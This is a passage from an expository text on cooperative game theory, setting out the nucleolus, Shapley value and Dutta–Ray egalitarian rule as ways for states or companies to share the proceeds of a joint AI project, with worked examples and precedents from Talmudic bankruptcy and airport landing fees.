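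Maggiorano and colleagues use the consistency property to compute the nucleolus of convex games. Their algorithm finds a coalition whose total payoff is the same throughout the least core, splits the game into one game for the coalition's members and another for the remaining partners, and repeats the process until each game has a single partner. Meinhardt (2025), in *Polynomial-Time Algorithms for Computing the Nucleolus*, argues that this method fails because the core and several other solutions also have the consistency property, so it is not enough to identify the nucleolus.

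The objection does not seem to hold against the procedure as Maggiorano and colleagues describe it. At each split they use only a total that is the same for every allocation in the least core, including the nucleolus, so they do not have to select one. Iñarra and colleagues describe an older method for convex games that relies on the same idea. In any case, the dispute concerns convex games, which always have a non-empty core, so it does not affect partners who cannot satisfy every group at once.

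### The cost of considering every coalition

A sequence of n − 1 programs is short, but each program may contain nearly as many conditions as there are coalitions, and thirty partners can form more than a billion coalitions. Benedek and colleagues timed their method on randomly generated games, using an ordinary desktop computer. It found the nucleolus in about 5 seconds for 20 partners, in 4 to 5 minutes for 25, and in 5 to 8 hours for 30, where the time depended on the type of game.

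Checking a proposed answer was faster. The shortened version of Kohlberg's test took from just under an hour to about three and a half hours for 30 partners. The original test did not finish within 12 hours even for 15 partners. For a dozen states or companies, then, computing time is no obstacle to using the nucleolus either, and a partner could check the result on its own computer.

The nucleolus, like the least core, is harder to compute for larger games. In some games, a short description, such as a map of a network, determines the worth of every coalition, and writing out all the worths would take far longer than reading the description. Finding the nucleolus from such a description is NP-hard for several kinds of game, including weighted voting games, in which a group wins if its members' combined votes reach a threshold.

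Some structured games allow a shortcut. In 2026, Lu and colleagues published a fast algorithm for their networks with public links, provided that every link has the same capacity. Potters and colleagues had covered such games only when the core was non-empty, while the new algorithm also works when public links have left the core empty. It searches directly for the coalition with the largest complaint among those whose totals are not yet settled, so it does not have to list all the coalitions. When capacities differ, computing the nucleolus is NP-hard even without public links.

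A second result concerns projects that need complete sets of resources. *Matroid Packing Games* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) studies games in which each player holds one item and a coalition is worth the number of separate complete sets it can assemble. A complete set might be a team that can cover every task, or a bundle that meets a quota for each type of resource. The simplest case with an empty core has three players, any two of whom form a complete set. All three together can still form only one, so each pair can claim the whole value. The nucleolus gives each player a third. Liu and colleagues prove that the nucleolus of these games is fast to compute whether or not the core is empty, because a manageable number of local comparisons can replace the conditions on all the coalitions.

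*Computing the Nucleon of Matching Games* (2026) gives a fast algorithm for finding the nucleon in games where players create value in pairs. The nucleon is a relative of the nucleolus that compares coalitions by the ratio of what they receive to what they are worth.

These algorithms would matter most for an AI project with hundreds or thousands of contributors, such as owners of individual data centres or network links. They work only if the project exactly fits the structure of one of these games. A handful of states with different technologies and outside options probably would not fit any of them, but there would be few enough states to use the general method.

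Far fewer worths affect the result than there are coalitions. Benedek and colleagues report a theorem by Reijnierse and Potters that, in every game, at most 2(n − 1) coalitions are enough to determine the nucleolus. Identifying those coalitions is as hard as finding the nucleolus, so the theorem saves the partners no computing, but it helps them see which estimates are worth arguing about.

In the four-partner example, a small change in the worth of AB, ACD, BCD, ABC or ABD would change somebody's share. Raising the worth of ABC from 108 to 110 moves one unit from D to C. The other nine worths don't affect the shares as long as they stay low enough. The pair CD could be worth as much as 20, the most that superadditivity allows here, without changing any partner's share.

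## The case for minimising the largest complaint

In a 1992 survey, the game theorist Michael Maschler retold an argument for the nucleolus that he had published with Bezalel Peleg and Lloyd Shapley. In it, the players ask an arbitrator to divide v(N). The arbitrator treats each coalition's excess as a measure of its dissatisfaction and helps the most dissatisfied coalitions first. When no division can help them further, the arbitrator tells them so and turns to the next most dissatisfied coalitions.

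Minimising the largest complaint gives the arbitrator an answer to everyone who loses out. In the three-partner example, A and B may object that (50, 40, 30) leaves them 10 short, but giving them more would leave another pair more than 10 short. Under any other division, the pair with the largest complaint could object that no group would be that far short at (50, 40, 30).

Sudhölter and Peleg (1998), in *Nucleoli as maximizers of collective satisfaction functions*, quote Maschler asking whether a division is more stable when the few highest excesses are as low as possible, or when they are slightly higher and many others are much lower. He concluded, "It is the lexicographic order that is hard to motivate".

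A small example shows what worried him. Suppose a leading partner and three smaller ones run a project that yields 120. Any three of the four could make 100 without the fourth, the leader could make 69 with any one smaller partner, and all other groups are worth nothing. Each partner belongs to three of the four groups of three, so those groups always receive 360 in total. The amounts they could make on their own add up to 400, so their complaints average 10. Only an equal split of 30 each holds all four complaints at 10, so it is the nucleolus. Each pair that includes the leader then has a complaint of 9.

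Moving one unit from each smaller partner to the leader raises the complaint of the three smaller partners, as a group, from 10 to 13. The other six complaints fall, three from 10 to 9 and three from 9 to 7. An arbitrator could reasonably prefer this division.

### The Lorenz reply

Sudhölter and Peleg answer Maschler with Lorenz dominance, a standard tool from the study of income inequality. One distribution of income Lorenz-dominates another if its poorest person, poorest two, poorest three and so on have at least as much in total, and at least one of these groups has more. For coalitions, this means adding up complaints from the largest downwards and preferring the division with the smaller totals. The comparison fits well because the complaints of all coalitions add up to the same amount under every division, just as a transfer between people leaves total income unchanged.

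No division Lorenz-dominates the nucleolus. If one did, it would have the smaller complaint at the first place where the two ordered lists differ, so it would beat the nucleolus in the lexicographic comparison, which no division can do. An arbitrator who judges equality between coalitions by Lorenz dominance will therefore find no division better than the nucleolus by that standard.

But other divisions pass the same test, and the comparison often does not rank them. The table gives the running totals for the project with a leader.

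| Largest complaints added up | Total at 30/30/30/30 | Total at 33/29/29/29 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 13 |
| 2 | 20 | 22 |
| 3 | 30 | 31 |
| 4 | 40 | 40 |
| 5 | 49 | 47 |
| 6 | 58 | 54 |
| 7 | 67 | 61 |

The nucleolus does better on the first three lines and worse from the fifth on, so neither division dominates the other and Maschler's dilemma arises again.

In the three-partner example, even the equal division passes the test, although it leaves A and B 20 short. The six complaints add up to −90 under any division. At 40/40/40 the lowest complaint is −40, so the other five add up to −50. Any other division gives some partner more than 40, so that partner's own complaint falls below −40 and the other five add up to more than −50. No division can therefore dominate the equal one. Sudhölter and Peleg also show that a division can pass their test and still lie outside a non-empty core.

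To single out the nucleolus, an arbitrator has to give the largest complaints far more weight than the rest. Elon Kohlberg showed in 1972 that the nucleolus minimises a weighted sum of the ordered complaints. Sudhölter and Peleg interpret this sum as a weighted version of the Gini index of inequality. In the ordinary Gini index the weights fall in equal steps, and with those weights the division 33/29/29/29 would score better than the nucleolus.

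The best reason for such steep weights is that a single group's departure may be enough to break up the project. Suppose every group has the same exit cost, and the partners consider any amount from 0 to 100 equally likely. Only the largest complaint then matters, and the chance that no group gains by leaving is 90% under the equal split and 87% under the alternative. If each group's exit cost were drawn separately from the same range, all seven positive complaints would matter, and the chances would be about 49% under the equal split and 53% under the alternative.

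Exit costs in a joint AI project would probably fall between uniform and uneven. Uniform costs, such as retraining, favour the nucleolus, while uneven ones, such as lost computing time, favour looking at all the complaints.

The argument from stability also supports the least core much better than it supports the later steps of the nucleolus. If exit costs are the same for every coalition, lowering the second-largest complaint does nothing more to keep the project together. Lowering it may help if exit costs differ, but then it is hard to justify giving the largest complaint absolute priority.

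### Rawls and the worst-off coalition

John Rawls argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that social and economic inequalities are unjust unless they benefit the worst-off members of society as much as possible. In a stricter version, once the worst off are doing as well as possible, institutions should do their best for the next worst off. The nucleolus follows the same order, minimising the largest complaint first and then the next largest. Iñarra and colleagues describe it as a Rawlsian rule for a society in which each coalition's welfare counts separately.

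Their own example shows how much depends on that last condition. Three players divide 42. Alone, each could make nothing, but players 1 and 2 could make 20 as a pair, 1 and 3 could make 30, and 2 and 3 could make 40. An equal split gives each player 14 and leaves the pair 2 and 3 with a complaint of 12. To reach the nucleolus, the arbitrator moves 10 units from player 1 to player 3. The players then have 4, 14 and 24, and each pair has a complaint of 2. A Rawlsian who looked at individual players would keep the equal split, because any other division leaves someone with less than 14. The nucleolus reduces the worst-treated pair's complaint by taking from player 1, who ends up with less than a tenth of the total.

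The two approaches can differ even when an equal split is stable. In a game that Sudhölter and Peleg describe, three players divide 12, and player 1 could make 6 with either of the others. Players 2 and 3 could make nothing together, and no player could make anything alone. If each player receives 4, every smaller group gets at least 2 more than it could make on its own. The nucleolus gives 6 to player 1 and 3 to each of the others, because this raises that minimum surplus from 2 to 3.

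Part of the explanation is that coalitions overlap and, unlike people, cannot be well or badly off. The complaint of A and B depends on what they receive together, however they share it. A poor partner without useful allies has no strong coalition whose complaint would justify giving it more. Its complaint as a coalition of one is also small, because it could make little alone.

Rawls also used a different baseline. He measured how well off people are by their share of goods that everyone needs, such as income and liberties, and he denied that bargaining strength could be a basis for justice. Excess is measured from what a group could take by leaving, so a partner with better outside options gets a larger share. Export controls that prevent a state from buying advanced chips would therefore reduce its share of the joint AI.

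A defender of the nucleolus can accept all this and still say that partners who join voluntarily are entitled to compare their shares with what they could have had otherwise. David Gauthier builds a theory of justice on a similar thought in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). His bargainers start from what each would have without an agreement. Each claims the most it could get while leaving the others no worse off than without one. A bargainer's relative concession is the fraction of that possible gain that it gives up:

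(claim − share received) / (claim − starting position)

Gauthier's principle is to make the largest relative concession as small as possible. This resembles the least core, but only individuals make claims. In the three-partner example, each partner starts from 0 and can claim all 120, so each concedes two-thirds and receives 40. The division does not depend on what pairs could obtain, and A and B together receive 20 less than they could get as a pair. Because a relative concession is a ratio, Gauthier does not need to compare one partner's benefits with another's. The least core needs a common unit because it adds up what the members of a coalition receive.

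Gauthier limits what each person may claim, because people would prefer to exclude anyone who demanded the proceeds of others' cooperation. On a strict reading, this caps each partner's claim at what that partner adds to the other two, which is 40 for A, 30 for B and 20 for C. Meeting every claim in full would then leave 30 units over, and the principle would not determine who gets them.

Neither philosopher gives a reason to count the complaints of coalitions as well as those of individuals. The obvious reason is that coalitions can leave, but a defender who gives that reason is again arguing from stability.

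### Consistency when some partners renegotiate

In the four-partner example, if C and D reopened the division of their 30, they would arrive at the same 19 and 11. If a rule always has this property, called consistency, renegotiation among some of the partners is pointless. This argument for the rule does not depend on treating coalitions as worst-off members of a group.

Everything depends on how we define the smaller problem. Let x be the original allocation and S the set of partners who renegotiate. In the reduced game that Morton Davis and Maschler introduced, S as a whole has x(S) to divide, and a smaller group T within S is worth

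max [v(T ∪ Q) − x(Q)]

where the maximum runs over all sets Q of partners outside S, including the empty set. So T recruits whichever settled partners leave it with the most after it has paid them their shares under x.

Suppose A has accepted 50, and B and C reopen the division of the remaining 70. B could recruit A, make 100, give A 50 and keep 50. C could recruit A, make 90, give A 50 and keep 40. These claims total 90, 20 more than the 70 available. If each gives up 10, B gets 40 and C gets 30, as before. The division also stays the same if A and B renegotiate, or A and C.

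If the partners had started from 40 each, B and C would have 80 to divide and claims of 60 and 50. If each gave up 15 of its claim, B would get 45 and C would get 35, so B would have a reason to reopen the deal.

Orshan and Sudhölter (2011), in *Nonsymmetric variants of the prekernel and the prenucleolus*, give the exact statement of Sobolev's theorem. If there are infinitely many potential players, the prenucleolus is the only rule that meets four conditions:

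- It selects exactly one allocation in every game.
- It is consistent in the sense of Davis and Maschler's reduced game.
- It is anonymous, so a player's name has no effect on its share.
- It is covariant. A change in the unit of account changes all shares in proportion, and if a player brings a separate asset that adds a fixed sum to every coalition it joins, its share rises by that sum.

Of the four conditions, only covariance rules out always dividing v(N) equally. If A also owned a patent that earned 30 a year for any group that included A, equal division would give B and C 10 each from the patent. Partners who think A should keep that income have a reason to reject equal division, but those who regard all such advantages as common property do not.

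The Shapley value, which gives each partner its average marginal contribution, meets every condition except consistency. Iñarra and colleagues note that it is consistent under a different definition of the reduced game. The theorem therefore supports the nucleolus only to the extent that Davis and Maschler's definition describes how the partners would renegotiate.

That definition is awkward when the core is empty, because B's claim to 50 and C's claim to 40 both rely on recruiting A, and A cannot join both. The claims make sense as bargaining positions, since each could be carried out if the other were not. But they also require A to be free to join a breakaway project after settling. If A's contract forbids this, B and C can make nothing outside the agreement and would have good reason to split their 70 equally. Partners need a binding agreement when the core is empty, but that agreement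 may remove the options on which the reduced game depends.

The theorem also depends on the condition about infinitely many players. Orshan and Sudhölter cite an example by Peleg and Sudhölter in which it fails without that condition. The result follows because a rule intended for any project that might ever arise has to meet the conditions across all of them. For a fixed list of states, some other rule may meet the same conditions.

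Founding members of a project may also want priority over later ones, which anonymity does not allow. Orshan and Sudhölter study the rules that remain without that condition. Two partners may then share a surplus unequally, but Orshan proved in 1994 that they must still give up equal amounts when their claims in the reduced game exceed what they have to divide.

Orshan and Sudhölter give a shorter proof for rules under which an idle partner, one who adds nothing to any group, receives nothing. Their game has two idle partners and two others who lose a unit by working together. One of those others must receive a negative share, so either idle partner could claim a positive amount by forming a group with only that partner. The idle partners therefore have equal claims but nothing to divide between them. Since each must receive nothing, both give up the same amount, whatever their rank.

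This result matters when the core is empty. In the three-partner example, every rule that meets the remaining three conditions gives 50, 40 and 30, even if it ranks the partners. In the four-partner example, under a mild further condition, C's share stays between 18 and 20 whether the rule ranks C above D or D above C. So partners who accept covariance and this form of consistency can do little to favour founders at the expense of groups that are already falling short.

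### Estates and runways

The best-known precedent for the nucleolus is about 2,000 years old. *Game Theoretic Analysis of a Bankruptcy Problem from the Talmud* (Aumann and Maschler, 1985) examines a passage from the Mishna, the text on which the Talmud's discussions are based. In the passage, a man dies owing 100, 200 and 300 to three creditors, and the Mishna prescribes a division for each of three possible sizes of the estate.

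| Estate | Creditor owed 100 | Creditor owed 200 | Creditor owed 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33⅓ | 33⅓ | 33⅓ |
| 200 | 50 | 75 | 75 |
| 300 | 50 | 100 | 150 |

The first line looks like equal division and the third like division in proportion to the debts, but the second fits neither. Aumann and Maschler found that each line is the nucleolus of a game in which a group of creditors is worth whatever remains of the estate after the other creditors are paid in full, or zero if nothing remains. With an estate of 200, the two larger creditors are worth 100 together, because that is what remains after the smallest creditor is paid its 100. Every other group that leaves out a creditor is worth nothing.

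Aumann and Maschler then found a rationale that needs no game theory. In another passage, two people hold a garment. One claims all of it and the other claims only half. The second concedes half to the first, and they split the contested half equally, which leaves them with three-quarters and one-quarter. Any two creditors in the table divide their combined total this way. With an estate of 200, the first two receive 125 between them. The creditor owed 100 concedes 25, the creditor owed 200 concedes nothing, and they split the remaining 100, which gives 50 and 75. They prove that every bankruptcy problem has exactly one division with this property, and that it is always the nucleolus.

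The passage is limited evidence that people find the nucleolus fair, because many authorities disagreed with it. Most of the major codifiers of Jewish law, including Maimonides, gave every creditor the same amount, up to what it was owed, which would mean 66⅔ each from an estate of 200.

Aumann and Maschler also say that the garment principle is closer to the kernel than to the nucleolus. Maschler and colleagues describe the kernel as a solution in which every pair of players splits the difference between the outcomes that each could impose on the other with the help of its best allies. The kernel and nucleolus coincide in bankruptcy games, so the Talmudic figures support balance between pairs but give no separate support to the nucleolus's lexicographic order, which Maschler found hard to justify.

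The modern precedent is airport charges. *Aircraft Landing Fees* (Littlechild and Thompson, 1977) used the Shapley value and the nucleolus to suggest ways of sharing the cost of a runway among types of aircraft. A runway long enough for the largest plane serves all the smaller ones at no extra cost. *Cost allocation and airport problems* (Thomson, 2014) gives an example with three airlines that would need runways costing 1, 2 and 3 if each built its own. They build one runway for 3 and must share the cost.

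Under the nucleolus, with costs c₁ to cₙ in ascending order, the airline with the smallest plane pays the lowest of c₁/2, c₂/3 and so on up to cₙ₋₁/n. In Thomson's case this is the lower of ½ and ⅔, so it pays ½. The second airline pays ¾, which is half of its cost of 2 after subtracting that ½, and the third pays the remaining 1¾. The first airline saves ½ compared with building alone. The other two together also save ½, since they pay 2½ for a runway that would cost them 3. No other division gives every group a saving of at least ½ and does as well for the groups with the next smallest savings.

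Practice seems to favour a different method. Thomson reports that people new to the problem often suggest splitting the cost of each section of runway equally among those who use it, and that this rule has been used for many years. The rule gives the Shapley value, with payments of ⅓, ⅚ and 1⅚.

A more serious limitation of both precedents, for partners in a joint AI, is that their games always have a non-empty core. In a bankruptcy game, every division that gives each creditor at least zero and no more than it is owed is in the core. The creditors outside any group receive at most what they are owed, so the group gets at least what would remain after paying them in full. In an airport game, splitting the cost of each runway section equally among its users never makes a group pay more than the cost of its own runway. The largest complaint is zero or less in both cases, so minimising it means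 widening the smallest safety margin.

The creditors lose money, but the game does not count an unpaid debt as a complaint. If each group's worth were the total of its debts, minimising the largest complaint would make all three creditors bear the same loss. With an estate of 200 and debts of 600, each would lose 133⅓, so the creditor owed 100 would have to pay 33⅓ into the estate. The Talmudic figures agree with the nucleolus only because the game assigns groups such low worths.

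An arbitrator for A, B and C has a harder task, because each pair could make 10 more by leaving. Thomson observes that even where leaving is impossible, what a group would pay on its own is still a meaningful standard for judging its share. That is a reason to take the pairs' complaints seriously in a binding agreement too. But no group of creditors or airlines in these precedents had to accept less than it could secure outside, so the precedents provide no evidence that people who must accept less would regard the nucleolus as fair.

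## Two rival principles: pay for contribution, or divide equally

The nucleolus bases shares on what groups of partners could take by leaving. One common objection is that a share should reflect what a partner adds to the joint project. Another is that all partners should get equal shares. Each idea leads to a different rule, and both rules divide the 120 among A, B and C differently than the nucleolus does.

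### Paying partners for what they add

Under the first principle, partners who contribute more to the groups they belong to should receive more, as Serrano puts it in *Cooperative Games: Core and Shapley Value* (2007). The obvious way to apply this is to give each partner what the project would lose without it: 40 for A, 30 for B and 20 for C. But these shares add up to only 90 of the 120, and a partner's contribution also depends on who has already joined.

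The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, deals with this by averaging over every order in which the partners could join one at a time. Each partner's share is the average of what it adds when it joins.

| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 100 | 20 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 30 | 90 |
| B, A, C | 100 | 0 | 20 |
| B, C, A | 40 | 0 | 80 |
| C, A, B | 90 | 30 | 0 |
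| C, B, A | 40 | 80 | 0 |
| Average | 45 | 40 | 35 |

For n partners, the share of partner i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over all coalitions S that do not contain i, and |S| is the number of members of S. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the members of S join before i. Hart (2008), in *Shapley Value*, describes the result as an a priori evaluation of a player's prospects, so it can also stand for what a partner might expect before anyone knows how the bargaining will go.

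At (45, 40, 35), A and B are 15 short of what they could make as a pair, A and C are 10 short, and B and C are 5 short. The largest complaint is 15, compared with 10 under the nucleolus and 20 under equal division. The shares are halfway between equal division (40, 40, 40) and the nucleolus (50, 40, 30). This happens in every superadditive game with an empty core and three partners who can make nothing alone.

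The Shapley value also depends on outside options, because it measures A's contribution partly by what A would add to B in a breakaway project, which both rules are meant to prevent. A partner who thinks the power to leave should not affect the shares would object to both rules, though less to the Shapley value.

### What the axioms assume

The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies four conditions. The shares must add up to v(N), interchangeable partners must receive the same amount, and an idle partner must receive nothing. The fourth condition is linearity, which requires that if a game is the sum of two others, each partner's share is the sum of its shares in those two. Shapley himself used three axioms, one of which covered both the total and the idle partners (Encyclopedia of Mathematics, *Shapley value*).

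The three-partner example shows why only one rule can meet all four conditions. Any game can be written as a sum of simpler ones. This one is the sum of a venture worth 100 that needs A and B, one worth 90 that needs A and C, one worth 80 that needs B and C, and a correction of −150 that applies only when all three are present and lowers the total from 270 to 120. In each simpler game, the partners it needs are interchangeable and anyone else contributes nothing, so the conditions require an equal split among the needed partners. A then receives 50 + 45 − 50 = 45, B receives 50 + 40 − 50 = 40, and C receives 45 + 40 − 50 = 35.

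Linearity is the condition that the nucleolus fails. Suppose the three partners also run a second service, which yields 150 and needs all of them. Applied to this service alone, either rule gives each partner 50. Applying the nucleolus to each service separately gives A, B and C totals of 100, 90 and 80, while applying it to both together gives them 95, 90 and 85. A would therefore insist on separate accounts and C on a single one. Under the Shapley value, the shares are 95, 90 and 85 either way, so the partners have no reason to disagree about the accounts.

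A defender of the nucleolus can answer that a single account is appropriate here because a pair that leaves gives up its part of both services. With 270 to divide, no pair gains by leaving, so there is no longer a shortfall to spread. Harris and colleagues also accept the loss of linearity in their scheme for paying creators, and point out that the most equal allocation in the least core keeps the other three properties.

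The argument from contribution does not depend on linearity anyway. The Shapley value is also the only rule that divides the whole yield, treats interchangeable partners alike and bases a partner's share solely on what that partner adds to each group. Suppose B and C find an improvement worth 3 a year to them, with or without A. What A adds to any group stays the same, and so does its Shapley share of 45. Under the nucleolus, A's share falls from 50 to 49, while B and C gain 2 each. A could fairly ask what it did to lose that unit. (The Shapley value never cuts a partner's share when its contributions rise, either, which the nucleolus cannot promise.)

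### When one partner is indispensable

The nucleolus and the Shapley value differ most when one partner is indispensable and the others can replace each other. Suppose A can produce 1 unit of benefit with either B or C, all three together also produce 1, and no group without A produces anything. The nucleolus gives the whole unit to A, while the Shapley value gives 2/3 to A and 1/6 each to B and C. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) uses a version with gloves, in which one agent holds the only right glove and two others each hold a left glove.

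A division is in the core only if A receives everything, because A can produce the full unit with either B or C. The Shapley value gives B something because, in one of the six possible orders of arrival, B arrives just after A and completes the pair. Garrido-Merchán interprets the Shapley value as a measure of what each agent contributes on average, and the core as a measure of what each can insist on.

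The next table rescales the project to 12 units and varies what A could make with just one of the others. B and C still can't make anything without A.

| Worth of A with B, or A with C | Nucleolus: A, B, C | Shapley value: A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6, 3, 3 | 6, 3, 3 |
| 8 | 8, 2, 2 | 6⅔, 2⅔, 2⅔ |
| 10 | 10, 1, 1 | 7⅓, 2⅓, 2⅓ |
| 12 | 12, 0, 0 | 8, 2, 2 |

Over this range, the nucleolus gives A everything it could make with just one of the others, and B and C split whatever the third member adds. B and C therefore get little as soon as they become close substitutes, well before one of them becomes unnecessary to A.

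A sole supplier of advanced chips could be in A's position if several partners can offer the electricity and buildings. So could the only holder of a model's weights. The objection to giving A everything is that A needs either B or C to run the AI, so whichever one takes part does necessary work for no share of the gain. This objection is stronger for weights than for chips, because making another chip takes a factory, but copying the weights costs almost nothing. The holder of the only copy may be in that position because of an agreement about where to store the weights.

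The simplest defense of the nucleolus is that C adds nothing to A and B, and that paying it encourages waste. Suppose B and C must each spend 1 unit to get ready. If B is already ready, C would receive 2 units under the Shapley value for getting ready too, so it would spend 1 unit even though it adds nothing to the project. Under the nucleolus C would receive nothing, so it would stay out, and A and B would split the 12 units equally. But under the nucleolus, B and C might each stay out for fear that the other will join. Partners may also want a spare supplier in case one fails, but then the third partner does add something, and v(N) should reflect that.

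B and C can also protect themselves by bargaining as one. A then needs the pair's agreement, and both rules give the pair 6. If B and C bargained separately, they would get 4 between them under the Shapley value and nothing under the nucleolus. The alliance holds only if neither makes a separate deal with A, and each has good reason to make one.

Finally, the partners can change the game before they divide anything. If they keep a second copy of the weights where any two of them can use it, B and C can make 12 without A, and both rules give each partner 4. The core is then empty, because every pair receives 8 but could make 12. This arrangement isn't possible with a supplier of chips, so a partner who finds 12, 0, 0 unacceptable in that case has to reject the nucleolus or cap the supplier's share in the founding agreement.

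### The power to leave as a ground for a larger share

An egalitarian objects to both rules. A and B can make 100 without C, perhaps through skill and effort, but perhaps also because they are rich or started early. On this view, none of these advantages entitles them to a larger share of the joint product. The objection is stronger for AI than for a shared runway, because leaving means building a competing system, which may make everyone less safe. Giving a partner more because it could do that is somewhat like giving in to a threat.

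Rewarding outside options also gives partners a reason to build them. Suppose B and C raise what they could make without A from 80 to 83, but never use the new capability. The joint project yields no more than before, but the nucleolus moves 2 units from A to B and C, and the Shapley value moves 1. B and C would therefore be willing to spend up to 2 units under the nucleolus, or 1 under the Shapley value, on preparing a rival AI solely to improve their bargaining position.

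The usual reply is that a partner who joins gives up what it could have earned elsewhere, and that compensating it for this loss does not reward a threat. That seems right when the alternative is a useful business. It does not justify compensating a breakaway group for what it would gain at other people's expense, for example by taking customers from the remaining partners or skipping safety tests. Anyone who relies on this reply should leave such gains out of v(S), even though they are part of what tempts the group to leave.

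Equal division avoids this dispute by giving A, B and C 40 each, so nobody has to estimate what any group could do alone. But someone must decide who counts as a partner. If C splits into two companies, each useless without the other, equal division raises their combined share from 40 to 60. The Shapley value raises it from 35 to 38⅓, and the nucleolus leaves it at 30. The nucleolus can also reward splitting in other cases. If there are two partners and both are indispensable, each gets half, but if one splits into two indispensable parts, those parts together get two-thirds.

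The other difficulty with equal division is that A and B may leave, since they are 20 short.

### As equal as the power to leave allows

Dutta and Ray (1989), in *A Concept of Egalitarianism Under Participation Constraints*, propose a rule for people who believe in equality but act selfishly. In their model, the members of a society choose a rule before anyone knows what resources they will have. They want the most equal division possible, but they know that a group that could do better alone may later leave. This possibility limits how equal the division can be, but it gives no one a moral claim to more. Jaffray and Mongin (2003) describe this as a mixture of normative and positive considerations, and credit it with laying the foundations for a theory of constrained egalitarianism.

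In a convex game, where partners add at least as much to larger groups as to smaller ones, the rule is easy to apply. The coalition with the highest worth per head divides its worth equally among its members. If coalitions tie, the largest one goes first. The remaining partners repeat the step, counting a group's worth as what it adds to the worth of the partners who already have shares, until everyone has a share.

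Suppose three partners have uses for an AI worth 100, 60 and 50 a year, and any group can train one for 30. Together they net 180. The egalitarian rule starts with the coalition that has the highest worth per head, which is the first partner alone, with 70. The second partner then adds 60 and the third adds 50, so the division is (70, 60, 50). The partner with the most valuable use pays the entire training bill, as it would alone, and gains nothing by joining. The nucleolus and the Shapley value both split the bill equally, which gives (90, 50, 40). Dutta and Ray find the same pattern under the egalitarian rule in a worker-owned firm, where the most productive members bear the whole set-up cost.

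Dutta and Ray prove that, in a convex game, this division is in the core and Lorenz-dominates every other division there. Lorenz dominance compares the partners' shares rather than the coalitions' complaints. In the first line of the earlier table, the nucleolus and the Shapley value are both (6, 3, 3), but Sudhölter and Peleg note that the Dutta–Ray division is (4, 4, 4). Nobody has a reason to leave this equal split, so on this view A has no claim to more than 4.

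Like equal division, the Dutta–Ray rule can make partners share income from a patent that only one of them owns. If A's patent earns 3 for any group that includes A, even A alone, the Dutta–Ray division becomes (5, 5, 5), while the nucleolus and the Shapley value both give (9, 3, 3).

The rule is harder to apply to games with an empty core. Dutta and Ray require a breakaway group to follow the same egalitarian rule, and they count its objection only if some member would gain and none would lose. They compare this to a constitution that sets how every firm shares its surplus, including firms started by people who left another firm. Under this definition, the only egalitarian division in the three-partner example is (50, 50, 20).

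| Rule | A | B | C | Complaint of AB | Complaint of AC | Complaint of BC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal division | 40 | 40 | 40 | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 45 | 40 | 35 | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| Nucleolus | 50 | 40 | 30 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Dutta–Ray | 50 | 50 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 10 |

A and B receive the 50 each that they would have if they left together and shared equally. A and C together receive 20 less than the 90 they could make, but an equal split would give A only 45, so A stays. B stays for the same reason. This division is less equal than the nucleolus, which moves 10 from B, one of the two richest partners, to C. The nucleolus fails Dutta and Ray's test because B would gain by leaving with A, and A would lose nothing.

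That outcome depends on A agreeing to leave for no gain. Dutta and Ray mention a variant in which every member of the breakaway group must gain, and it has a solution in every superadditive game. In the example, it allows both (50, 40, 30), which happens to be the nucleolus, and (50, 30, 40). The original rule may have no solution outside convex games, as *Axiomatizations of Dutta-Ray's egalitarian solution on the domain of convex games* (2021) also notes.

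The indispensable-partner game is one of Dutta and Ray's examples of this failure. A and either ally can make 12 together, and an equal split between the two would give A 6, so A must receive more than 6 to stay. There is no smallest amount above 6, so there is no most equal division. The variant allows A exactly 6 and gives the others 3 each. A sole supplier would receive 12 under the nucleolus, 8 under the Shapley value, 6 under the variant and 4 under equal division.

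A breakaway group would also probably not follow a charter it has just abandoned. If A and B could leave and split their 100 as 55 and 45, A would again have a reason to leave. Partners who want to rely on the Dutta–Ray rule need a way to hold departing groups to it.

### People who add nothing, and people who are not partners

The nucleolus and the Shapley value both give an idle partner nothing. The Shapley value does so because all the partner's marginal contributions are zero. If an idle partner had a positive share under the nucleolus, adding it to a group would add that share but no worth, so the groups with the largest complaint would all be groups without it. Moving a little of its share to the other partners would then reduce all those complaints at once. The same reasoning shows that every allocation in the least core gives an idle partner nothing. If an idle fourth partner joined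 A, B and C, equal division would give it 30 of the 120.

Many of the people a powerful AI affects are in the same position as idle partners. Someone who loses a job to it, or lives in a country it destabilises, adds nothing to what any coalition can make. Admitting these people as partners would not help them under either rule, because v measures what coalitions obtain and leaves out the harm they do. Both rules base a person's share on their power to help or obstruct the project, however badly the AI affects them. For example, if the law lets residents near a data centre refuse permission for it, the project needs their consent and both rules will give them a share.

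People whose writing or images went into the training data are somewhere in between. The developers need a lot of this material, but they can usually do without any one person's. Each contributor is then as replaceable as B or C was to A, and the nucleolus may give contributors nothing unless they bargain as a group.

A defender of either rule can reply that these claims come before the division. The partners, or the governments that regulate them, first set aside money for compensation or a public fund, and the rule divides only what remains, v(N). This fairly answers the charge that the rule treats outsiders as worthless, but it doesn't settle how much to set aside. If the partners alone decide the amount, the people affected depend on their goodwill.

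The effect of setting money aside also depends on whether a group that leaves still has to pay. Suppose A, B and C set aside 12 of their 120. The nucleolus of the remaining 108 is (46, 36, 26), so each partner gives up 4. If a group that leaves can avoid the payment, every pair is now 18 short of what it could get by leaving, up from 10. If any group that runs such an AI owes the same 12, the shares are the same but every pair is only 6 short. The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (1982) requires a payment of the second kind. States that extract minerals from their continental shelf more than 200 nautical miles from the coast generally owe up to 7% of the value, for distribution among the parties to the convention, whether they work alone or with partners.

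## Whose complaint counts as largest: amounts, heads and proportions

A partner may agree that the largest complaint should be as small as possible and still object to how the nucleolus measures complaints. The nucleolus treats all shortfalls of 10 as equal, regardless of the group's size or how much it could make. A shortfall of 10 averages 5 per partner in a group of two, but half a unit per partner in a group of twenty. It is half of what a group worth 20 could make and a tenth of what a group worth 100 could make.

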